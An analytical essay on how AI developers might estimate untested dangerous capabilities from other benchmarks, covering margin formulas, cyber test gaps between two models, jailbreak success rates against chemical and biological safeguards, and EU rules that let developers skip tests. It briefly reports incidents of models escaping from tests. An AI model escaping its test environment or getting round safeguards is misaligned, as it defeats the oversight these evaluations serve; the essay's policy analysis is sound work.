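
The best argument for extrapolating is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. This sum is called the first component. It would account for all the differences if the scores all rose and fell together, but only about an eighth of them if eight benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

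Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The paper also cites similar results from two earlier studies. A single factor explained 85% of the variation in one, and three factors explained 82% in the other.

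They then used the components to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a different kind of task, in which the model acts as an agent and works through several steps. The extrapolation was accurate even though it used only models weaker than GPT-3.5. However, the researchers had two advantages that a developer who has not run a test may lack. They had agent scores for the weaker models, so they could measure how those scores were linked to the ordinary benchmarks. They also found that programming ability mattered most for the agent tasks, so they did not have to rely on general ability alone.

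The general factor looks smaller in newer data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variance. The models and benchmarks were different, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores, so this does not prove that abilities have become less correlated.

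Epoch's second component was only borderline significant, but a staff member recognised it immediately. Models scored high on it if they were good at working with computers and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models. Epoch takes this as slight evidence that models become good at what their developers work on.

The number of factors also depends on which tests a study includes. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI studies disagree partly because their tests lack comparable coverage. The eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used do not measure whether a model can help with a weapon, and neither do the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's first component. A general factor in mathematics and programming scores is therefore indirect evidence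 about a model's ability to help with chemical weapons.

#### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

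Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, "general intelligence" describes how abilities correlate, not how many there are. A model can therefore be good at many things without its performance on any of them predicting how well it would do on an untested one.

This difference matters a great deal when a safety test has not been run. In the deep world, a dangerous skill rises with the general score whether or not anyone wants it to, but in the contingent world it rises only if it overlaps with something the developer is working on. For example, few customers pay for help with nerve agents, but many pay for help with drug synthesis, which uses some of the same chemistry. Extrapolating in the contingent world therefore requires knowing what the developer trained the model to do, and developers publish little about that.

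#### The correlations that matter

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Predicting a model's rank from a benchmark in a different category is therefore only a little less accurate than predicting it from one in the same category, at least among mathematics, coding and reasoning.

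These correlations are probably too encouraging for a safety decision. Epoch warns that they come from few models and that a wide range of release dates raises them, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. A developer, however, needs to compare models released close together.

A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.90 with some test across all models, and that recent models differ from each other in general ability only a third as much. If the scatter around the trend is the same, the correlation among recent models is

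(0.90 ÷ 3) ÷ √(1 − 0.90² + (0.90 ÷ 3)²) ≈ 0.57.

The trend still predicts scores with the same error in points, but it now predicts poorly which of two recent models is more dangerous. A developer should therefore calculate its safety margin from the scatter around the trend rather than the correlation.

### How wide the margin has to be

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's method for linking scores, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. A fitted curve can then convert a model's index value into its expected score on each benchmark. The same approach could estimate a model's score on a test it has not taken, provided that enough earlier models have taken that test.

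In the simplest version, a developer plots the earlier models' scores on a chemistry test against their general scores and draws the best straight line through the points. It reads the new model's expected chemistry score off the line and adds a margin:

margin = *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *d*² ÷ (*n* − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of earlier models, *s* is their typical distance from the line, and *d* is the new model's distance above the average general score, in standard deviations. The value of *t* depends on *n* and on how much confidence the developer wants. Inside the square root, the 1 allows for the new model's own distance from the line. The second term allows for error in the height of the line, and the third for error in its slope, which matters more the further the new model's general score is from the average.

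Suppose there are 12 earlier models with a spread of 6 points around the line, and the new model is 2.5 standard deviations above their average. For 95% confidence that the true score is not higher than the limit, *t* is 1.81. The margin is

1.81 × 6 × √(1 + 0.083 + 0.568) ≈ 14 points.

If the danger begins at 70 and the line predicts 60, the developer cannot clear the model because the upper limit is 74. The developer could clear it if the line predicted 55.

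With data from 50 earlier models, the margin would fall to about 11. Even unlimited data would lower it only to about 10, because the new model would still lie some distance from the line. With 12 earlier models, a model of average ability needs a margin of about 11, and the most capable model, which usually worries people most, needs 3 points more.

The spread of 6 was an assumption, and Epoch's correlations suggest how much it could vary. Suppose scores on the missing test have a standard deviation of 13 points among the earlier models. If *r* is the correlation between that test and the score used to predict it, the spread around the line is roughly 13 × √(1 − *r*²). The table simplifies by treating Epoch's rank correlations as ordinary ones.

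| Correlation in Epoch's data | *r* | Spread around the line | Margin for 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest between a benchmark and the index | 0.96 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Median between a benchmark and the index | 0.90 | 5.7 | 13 |
| Median between two benchmarks | 0.73 | 8.9 | 21 |
| Lowest between a benchmark and the index | 0.46 | 11.5 | 27 |

The index correlations are somewhat inflated because the index includes each of the benchmarks. An untested capability might behave like the benchmark in the first row or the one in the last, and a developer can't tell which without testing some models for it.

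Twelve models with both scores would be a good number. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper with the same title, chrisg777 describes an attempt to predict METR's results from one benchmark at a time. The median benchmark explained 62% of the variation, less than the combined scale did. The benchmarks that did better each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their success was probably luck. chrisg777 also reports that some predicted scores were far off and that the errors formed patterns, whereas the formula assumes they don't.

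#### What the formula leaves out

A straight line fits poorly near the top and bottom of a test's scoring range, where scores level off and the line may predict more than 100%. Researchers can fit an S-shaped curve instead, but one point then represents more ability in some parts of the curve than in others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about Epoch's index, where the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. A margin of 14 points is therefore meaningful only on the test the developer calculated it for, and 14 points on the index would represent a different amount of caution.

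The formula also relies on the new model's general score being correct. If weak elicitation lowered that score, the prediction for the missing test will be too low as well.

Most importantly, the formula assumes that the new model differs from the line for the same sorts of reasons as the old ones did. It measures only ordinary scatter, so if the developer gave the new model special training in the untested skill, it can't show how far off the prediction could be. Similarly, dividing the macaque dose by a safety factor could not account for cells that the macaques lacked.

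### Equal general scores and unequal hacking

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 show how large such a departure can be. On Anthropic's version of the index Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, and the 95% intervals, which are 8 to 9 points wide, overlap almost completely. But Anthropic found clear differences between them on cyberattack tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
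| Open-source software: found at least a memory flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete working attack | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The two newer models were about equally good at finding software flaws, but Opus 5 was much worse at turning them into working attacks. If Anthropic had run the Firefox test only on Opus 5 and assumed that Mythos 5, with the same general score, would do as well, it would have underestimated Mythos 5 by 36 percentage points, more than twice the 14-point margin. For the multi-stage attacks, the error would have been 13 points, just within the margin.

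Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that model size also matters, because a larger model may gain more on the hardest tasks than on everyday ones. The index measures neither cause, so a developer would have to allow for each separately.

Opus 5 produced complete attacks on Firefox about six times as often as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks this probably came from general improvement. That supports extrapolating from general capability, but it is worrying for safety. Leaving a subject out of training can keep a model behind others with the same general score, but it may not keep the model below a fixed threshold. Mowshowitz expects the approach to gain only a little time.

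Other cyber tests gave a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it similar to Mythos 5 overall. Opus 5 completed the attack on one company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. So whether Opus 5 is weaker at hacking depends on which part of hacking a test measures.

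The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them, but it drew "no strong conclusion" about industrial control systems, where the model had made limited progress. It also measured a gap in the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but declined to assume that the gap applied to other capabilities.

#### The same two models in biology

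Opus 5 was not clearly weaker than Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. It scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, and about the same on most of the other tests. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model for developing novel weapons.

Part of its evidence was an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work.

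Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He argues that what matters is how much a clever user could get out of the model, and that such a user would not let it sit idle for eight hours. Better instructions might have fixed the problem, and three runs is a small sample.

The ranking mattered because Anthropic applied lighter biology safeguards to Opus 5 than to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A human trial might therefore have changed a decision, despite Anthropic's reason for skipping such trials. Anthropic said the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare experts came from a human exercise. Each team of PhD-level biologists worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without plant disease specialists did better than all three teams with them. Anthropic did not repeat the exercise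 with Opus 5, even though this kind of test had been the most informative about Mythos 5, the model it used for comparison.

### From a written protocol to laboratory work

Within biology, a result on describing a procedure can also fail to transfer to carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

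That figure would have badly overpredicted success at laboratory work in the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. Of the 76 novices without AI models, 5 completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main endpoint. Multiplying their odds of success by 4.7 gives a predicted success rate of about 25% for the 77 people with AI models, or 19 people. Only 4 succeeded, and the trial found no significant benefit.

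The trial could not rule out a smaller benefit. The two studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so practical skill may not account for the whole difference.

CSIS offers an explanation that compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder. A model can supply some rungs, but people must supply the others, such as materials, equipment and hands-on skill. This explanation could hold even if the models are as good at laboratory biology as at writing. A novice with a good protocol still lacks several rungs, while a trained biologist may lack only the protocol. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much the same models would help experts. Anthropic's chemistry tests support this, since Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more.

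The ladder is also the best argument for testing nuclear-weapons capabilities only lightly. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot provide centrifuges or uranium, so a high score would not mean that an ordinary user could build a bomb. The argument is weaker for states, since CSIS cites work suggesting that AI could lower the barriers for governments that already have the scientists and the industry. It is also weaker for radiological weapons, which only scatter radioactive material and need no enrichment.

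Predicting laboratory success from written protocols would have overstated the danger, while the mistake about Mythos 5 in the Firefox example would have understated it. A developer cannot tell from the tested scores which kind of error it is making.

### Do safeguards move together?

A developer that has not tested its model's chemistry capability might extrapolate from its safeguards instead. If they work well against biological misuse, they may also work against chemical misuse, and the model's exact skill in chemistry would then matter less.

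Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides some evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, attacks their safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them, and reports how often a single attempt succeeds. These are its results for three models in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Biological ÷ chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 1.1 |
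| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1 |

The three models are in the same order in both columns, as expected if a developer builds its chemical and biological safeguards in similar ways. But the orders would match by chance one time in six, and two of the models come from the same company. Gray Swan has run both tests on 54 models, and the full set of results would be much better evidence.

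The order of the success rates is more reliable than the size of the difference between them. Applying Gemini 4 Neon's ratio of biological to chemical success to Astra's chemical result would have predicted a biological rate of 1.5%, about half the true figure. The difference grows with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 51% chance of at least one success at a rate of 1.4%, and a 77% chance at 2.9%.

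Developers also choose safeguards separately for each subject. Anthropic gave Opus 5 cyber safeguards close to those of Fable 5 but kept its chemical and biological protections at the level of Opus 4.8. A strong result in one subject may therefore reflect where the company put its effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, found that the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards could differ between subjects, and that it differed more than a hundredfold between models.

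Safeguard results go out of date faster than capability results, because a developer can change a filter without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

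Developers have little need to guess about safeguards, because they can test, without synthesising anything, whether a model will answer a question about a chemical weapon. Gray Swan's testing of 54 models shows that outsiders can run such tests routinely. But a low rate of successful attacks does not show how much a successful one would help the attacker, so the developer still needs to estimate the capability.

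### When extrapolation is defensible

A developer can reasonably predict a model's score on a test it did not run from the model's score on another test when it has results on both for a dozen or so other models, including recent ones, and uses the scatter in those results to set the margin. The two tests should also draw on the same skills. Results on one set of virology questions could reasonably stand in for results on another set, but not for hands-on laboratory work. The developer must also be able to say that it did not specially train the new model in the skills either test measures, or remove any of those skills. Outsiders can seldom check this, so the developer should state it in the system card.

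With less data, a developer may still be able to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research. A model that scores lower on every related test is unlikely to score higher on the missing one, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the missing score. This argument fails when the results are mixed, as they were for Opus 5 in biology.

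Evidence from a tested capability can be much weaker if the developer uses it only to add safeguards for an untested one. If a model does very well in biology and the developer wrongly assumes it is dangerous in chemistry too, some questions are blocked unnecessarily. Using a low biology score to clear a model in chemistry risks a far more serious error, so it should require measured chemistry results from at least some earlier models. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, so a model that crosses the threshold in biology already triggers precautions for both. The risk is that developers will also use reassuring biology results to clear a model in chemistry.

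A developer can also check the prediction with a small test of the missing capability, such as giving the new model part of the chemistry test in the example with 12 models. If the link still holds, a full score should be more than 14 points above the line only about one time in twenty. A partial test would need a somewhat wider limit to allow for its own error. If the result exceeded that limit, the developer would have reason to run the whole test before release and to recheck any other model it had cleared with the same line.

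## Rules that let a developer leave tests out

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets developers leave out some tests of a new model if the model seems no more dangerous than an earlier one. Companies can choose to use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

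### A margin without a number

Developers that sign must assess at least four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and mass manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

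The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model improves.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may not have got the best out of the model, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because people get round them or switch them off.

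The Code gives no number or formula for the safety margin, so the developer chooses its size. The developer must describe the margin in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold.

Past accuracy is the most useful item on the list, because it lets a developer base the margin on data, as toxicologists can with fully tested chemicals. A developer whose earlier predictions of chemistry scores were up to 12 points too low would struggle to defend a margin of 5 points. But the Code mentions past accuracy only as an example, and a developer may account for errors in some other way.

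One provision deals directly with a missing test. Developers normally have to let independent outsiders evaluate a model for each risk. If a developer searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them. It must then account for the added uncertainty in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles the factor toxicologists apply for a missing study, but nobody has proposed a numerical value for it, such as the 3 or 10 used in toxicology.

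### When one model can stand in for another

A developer can also leave out the external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It makes this claim separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- The developer has completed the full risk assessment for it, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out qualifies without any of this.
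- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk.
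- The developer knows of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

Under the Code, lightweight benchmarks and the absence of any known reason for concern are enough to exempt a model. This is a lower standard than proof, although Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared the external testing of eight developers' models with this part of the Code, summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

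The provision for older models is generous too. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and its release date alone meets the first condition for a reference model. There was a practical reason for the provision, since no model could have completed an assessment that the Code had only just defined. The provision matters less each year, because few new models from leading developers score below those of early 2025.

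Developers must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison to allow for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference. This is hard to reconcile with accepting scores that are roughly equal. Suppose the reference scores 30% on a benchmark and the new model 29%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 points.

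The developer can then be 95% confident only that the new model is no more than about 3.7 points better than the reference (1.645 × 2.83 − 1). To be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the developer would need it to score about 25%. A more precise benchmark would reduce this gap, but a lightweight one may have too few questions to be precise.

### What the exemption removes

A developer whose model qualifies no longer has to do the following:

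- have outsiders evaluate the model before release
- give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards
- update the Model Report every six months, which otherwise applies to its most capable models
- publish a summary of the Model Report.

The developer can skip the six-monthly updates only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. The developer still has to evaluate the model itself, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why both models qualify.

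METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based on the Code, goes further by also letting the developer run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds". METR warns that its draft may not fully follow the Code. The Code's reference to "reduced" parts of the assessment gives METR's reading some support, but none of the Code's specific exemptions shortens the developer's own tests.

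The last exemption on the list lets the developer skip publishing a summary, so outsiders may never learn that it left out a test or which model it used as the reference.

The exemption ends if the reference model loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it left out. During that time it can keep selling the exempted model, as long as it still considers that model's own risks acceptable. Six months is a long time, because the developer obtained the exemption by arguing that the two models were alike, so a serious fault in one is a reason to suspect the other.

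The rule is stricter when the developer changes the model itself. If the change materially undermines the case for safety, for example by adding new tools, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

### Who checks the claim

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

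The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The similar-model exemption affects both duties, so a developer relying on it would probably have had to say so in its reply.

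On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. The steps made public so far are requests for information, which can come before a formal investigation.

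No dispute over a similar-model claim had become public by early December 2026. That reveals little about how often developers use the exemption, because they have to send their justification only to the AI Office.

Critics doubt that the office can check what it receives. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that companies do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions in their own right. The Code partly meets this objection because signatories must track their key decisions and provide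 evidence of them on request, but the office has to know what to request.

According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. These tests would be especially valuable for a model with this exemption, because it may not have had an independent evaluation.

### METR's three conditions

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. A developer that adopts it can rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

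1. The model scores below a set level on every benchmark of general capability. The template suggests levels conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
2. The model also scores below a set level on every cheap test related to a hazard. These levels should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.
3. The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

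If any condition fails, the developer must run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. If these cannot rule out a hazardous capability, the developer must add the necessary safeguards or halt development until it can add them.

The template leaves the levels blank but lists reference scores beside them. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its level for that test at 45%. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities, so it recommends setting the levels conservatively.

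This rule compares every model with the same fixed level, whereas the Code compares each model with another that the developer chooses. A series of small improvements will therefore eventually reach METR's limit. But the limit becomes less useful as the field advances. Hardly any new model from a leading developer in 2026 would be below the best scores of early 2024. The template lets developers revise their levels after an internal review. If a developer raised them every time its models came close, the fixed limit would offer no more protection than a comparison with last year's model.

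### A weaker model that is better at hacking

Suppose that a company has a fully assessed model and trains a smaller one for security firms. It fine-tunes the smaller model on reports of software flaws and on working attacks. The new model is worse at almost everything else:

| Test | Reference model | New model | Limit under METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78% | 72% | 80% |
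| Biology protocols | 43% | 40% | 45% |
| Finding flaws in code | 30% | 29% | 35% |
| Complete attack on a network | 10% | 40%, but nobody has run the test | none |

All the figures are invented. The last test is expensive, and the company would like to leave it out for the new model.

METR's template lets the company skip testing the new model, because the model is below all three limits and the company did not train it on chemical or biological data. The template's third condition does not mention security data, so the company may treat the model as safe without discovering that it carries out complete attacks four times as often as the reference model.

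The choice of cheap test matters here because METR's main example for cyberattacks is a benchmark that measures how well a model detects flaws in code, while the hypothetical fine-tuning mostly improved what the model does after finding one. Real models can differ in the same way, as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did on Anthropic's Firefox tests. METR also suggests Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that would be more likely to reveal the improvement. A developer could fix the template more directly by extending the third condition to special training in any of the hazards it lists.

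The Code handles this model better. In biology, the new model can probably count as similarly safe, and the company can leave out the external evaluation. In cybersecurity, a score of 29% against 30% seems to satisfy the benchmark condition, at least before the company adds a margin for measurement error. But the company knows that it trained only the new model on working attacks. This difference could foreseeably raise the risk, so the new model does not qualify as similarly safe, and outsiders have to evaluate it for cyberattacks. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company also loses the exemption from six-monthly updates.

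A model has to meet every condition in the rule, so a low benchmark score cannot cancel out a known reason for concern. The company would therefore be wrong to argue that the training made no material difference because the score did not rise. But the company is the first to judge what was foreseeable. A developer that had mixed the same security data into a much larger training set might sincerely think the data unimportant, and the AI Office would have to notice it in a description of the training set.

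### Late, thin and missing reports

Developers were releasing models without safety reports before the Code existed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The first version of the card was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google had called the model experimental and said the company had already tested it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, presenting it as the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card about six weeks later.

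Without a report, customers and researchers could not check any test results while they were deciding whether to use the model, though the developer may still have run the tests. A report that appears six weeks late also cannot influence the decision to release.

Surveys suggest that these were not isolated cases:

| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | 7 companies | 3 reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm |
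| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 companies | Average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
| AI Agent Index, February 2026 | 30 AI agents | 25 had no published results from internal safety tests |

The three surveys measure different things. The first, in which the three companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is the most relevant to missing dangerous-capability tests. The transparency index also covers topics such as training data and energy use, and its organisers changed the questions and the sample between editions, so the fall from 58 to 40 is not purely a change in behaviour. Many of the agents in the third survey run on another company's model, which may have its own system card. All of this evidence predates August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine developers.

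### Are minor updates worth testing?

Developers have sound reasons for not testing every release fully. Many updates make a model cheaper or faster without adding any dangerous skill. Anthropic skipped some costly tests of Opus 5 because it did not expect them to change its assessment. The Code partly supports this reasoning, since it calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk and says developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

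Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a team that tested one model at a time could complete about 12 a year. If it spent a month on a trivial update, it would have less time to test a new model.

The objection is that small differences accumulate. Suppose that a fully tested model scores 50 on some measure of danger, that models become dangerous at 60, and that a developer regards any increase of up to 2 points as minor. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it can release versions at 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 without another full test. The fifth version is dangerous, even though the developer correctly judged each increase to be minor. If the developer instead compared each version with the fully tested model, the second version, at 54, would need a new test.

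Uncertainty also accumulates across versions, even if the benchmark scores do not rise, so the margin has to grow. Suppose an untested skill changes between versions by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. After one step, the developer needs a margin of 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points, to be 95% confident that it has covered the change. After nine independent steps, the standard deviation is 3 × √9 = 9 points, and the developer needs a margin of about 15. If the same kind of training pushes the skill upwards every time, the changes add up in full, and even 15 points may be far too small a margin.

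Whether the Code allows such a chain depends on what counts as a full assessment. If an exempted model loses its reference, its developer has to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. This implies that the assessment was incomplete before, so the model could not serve as the reference for the next one. On this reading, every reference model must be either fully assessed or from before July 2025. A developer could argue instead that an assessment is complete once the developer has done everything still required after the exemptions. The stricter reading fits the text better, and the AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance.

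Other rules avoid the problem more plainly. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared each new model with the last fully tested one. METR's template for developers behind the frontier also lets them argue from another model's general capabilities, but only if somebody has already run and reported that model's evaluations.

None of these rules requires a full test of every release. A developer could keep skipping tests for minor updates if it stated each time which model it last tested fully, how many versions it had released since, and the total rise in scores. In the example, the version that scored 54 would then be reported as a rise of 4 points over two releases rather than as another increase of 2.

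## One skipped test worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI model but skipped the laboratory trial that would best show whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon. It ran cheaper written tests instead. The developer can release the model with its ordinary safeguards, release it with strict ones, or hold it back and run the trial. The example and all its numbers are imaginary.

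The substitution is realistic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Score at which the model counts as dangerous | 70 |
| Predicted score | 50 |
| Allowance for errors in the prediction | 14 |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | 8 |
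| Chance that the written tests are a false guide | 10% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if they are | 50% |
| Harm from a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards | 200 |
| Cost of strict safeguards, which prevent all the harm | 10 |
| Cost of the trial, which always gives the right answer | 4 |

The scores are on a 100-point scale that stands in for the result of the trial. The harm and the costs are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The harm of 200 is an average over everything that might happen after the release. For example, it would fit a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster costing 20,000.

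### Does the model pass?

Using results from earlier models that took both kinds of test, the developer is 95% confident that prediction error has made the score no more than 14 points too low. It is also 95% confident that better prompting and tools would add no more than 8 points.

If the two errors are independent, the combined allowance is

√(14² + 8²) ≈ 16 points.

The upper bound on the score is then 66, and the model passes. If the errors always move together, the allowances add up to 22, the bound is 72, and the model fails. The test results are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the developer assumes about the errors. The model fails once the correlation between the errors reaches about 0.63.

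The errors are probably somewhat correlated. If the developer trained this model to use tools in a new way, prompts designed for older models may understate what it can do, and the trend among older models may also predict its score badly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that simple methods for combining confidence in several safety claims often depend on a doubtful assumption of independence. Unless the developer has evidence that the errors are nearly independent, it should not clear the model based on the bound of 66.

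*Safety Cases* (2024) also recommends caution, because it is hard to rule out that changes made after release will make AI systems dangerous. An argument that a model lacks a capability is therefore conservative only if it includes a large margin, though a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### When the proxy is a false guide

Even the bound of 72 assumes that the written tests help predict laboratory work with this model. The case more favourable to the developer, in which the errors are independent, shows how much that assumption matters. If the errors also follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 16.1 ÷ 1.645, or 9.8 points. The threshold is 20 points above the prediction, about two standard deviations, so the chance that the model is dangerous is about 2%.

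Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what such a figure leaves out. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the full probability, one has to add the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of the bad outcome in that case. With the inputs above, this gives

0.9 × 0.021 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.069.

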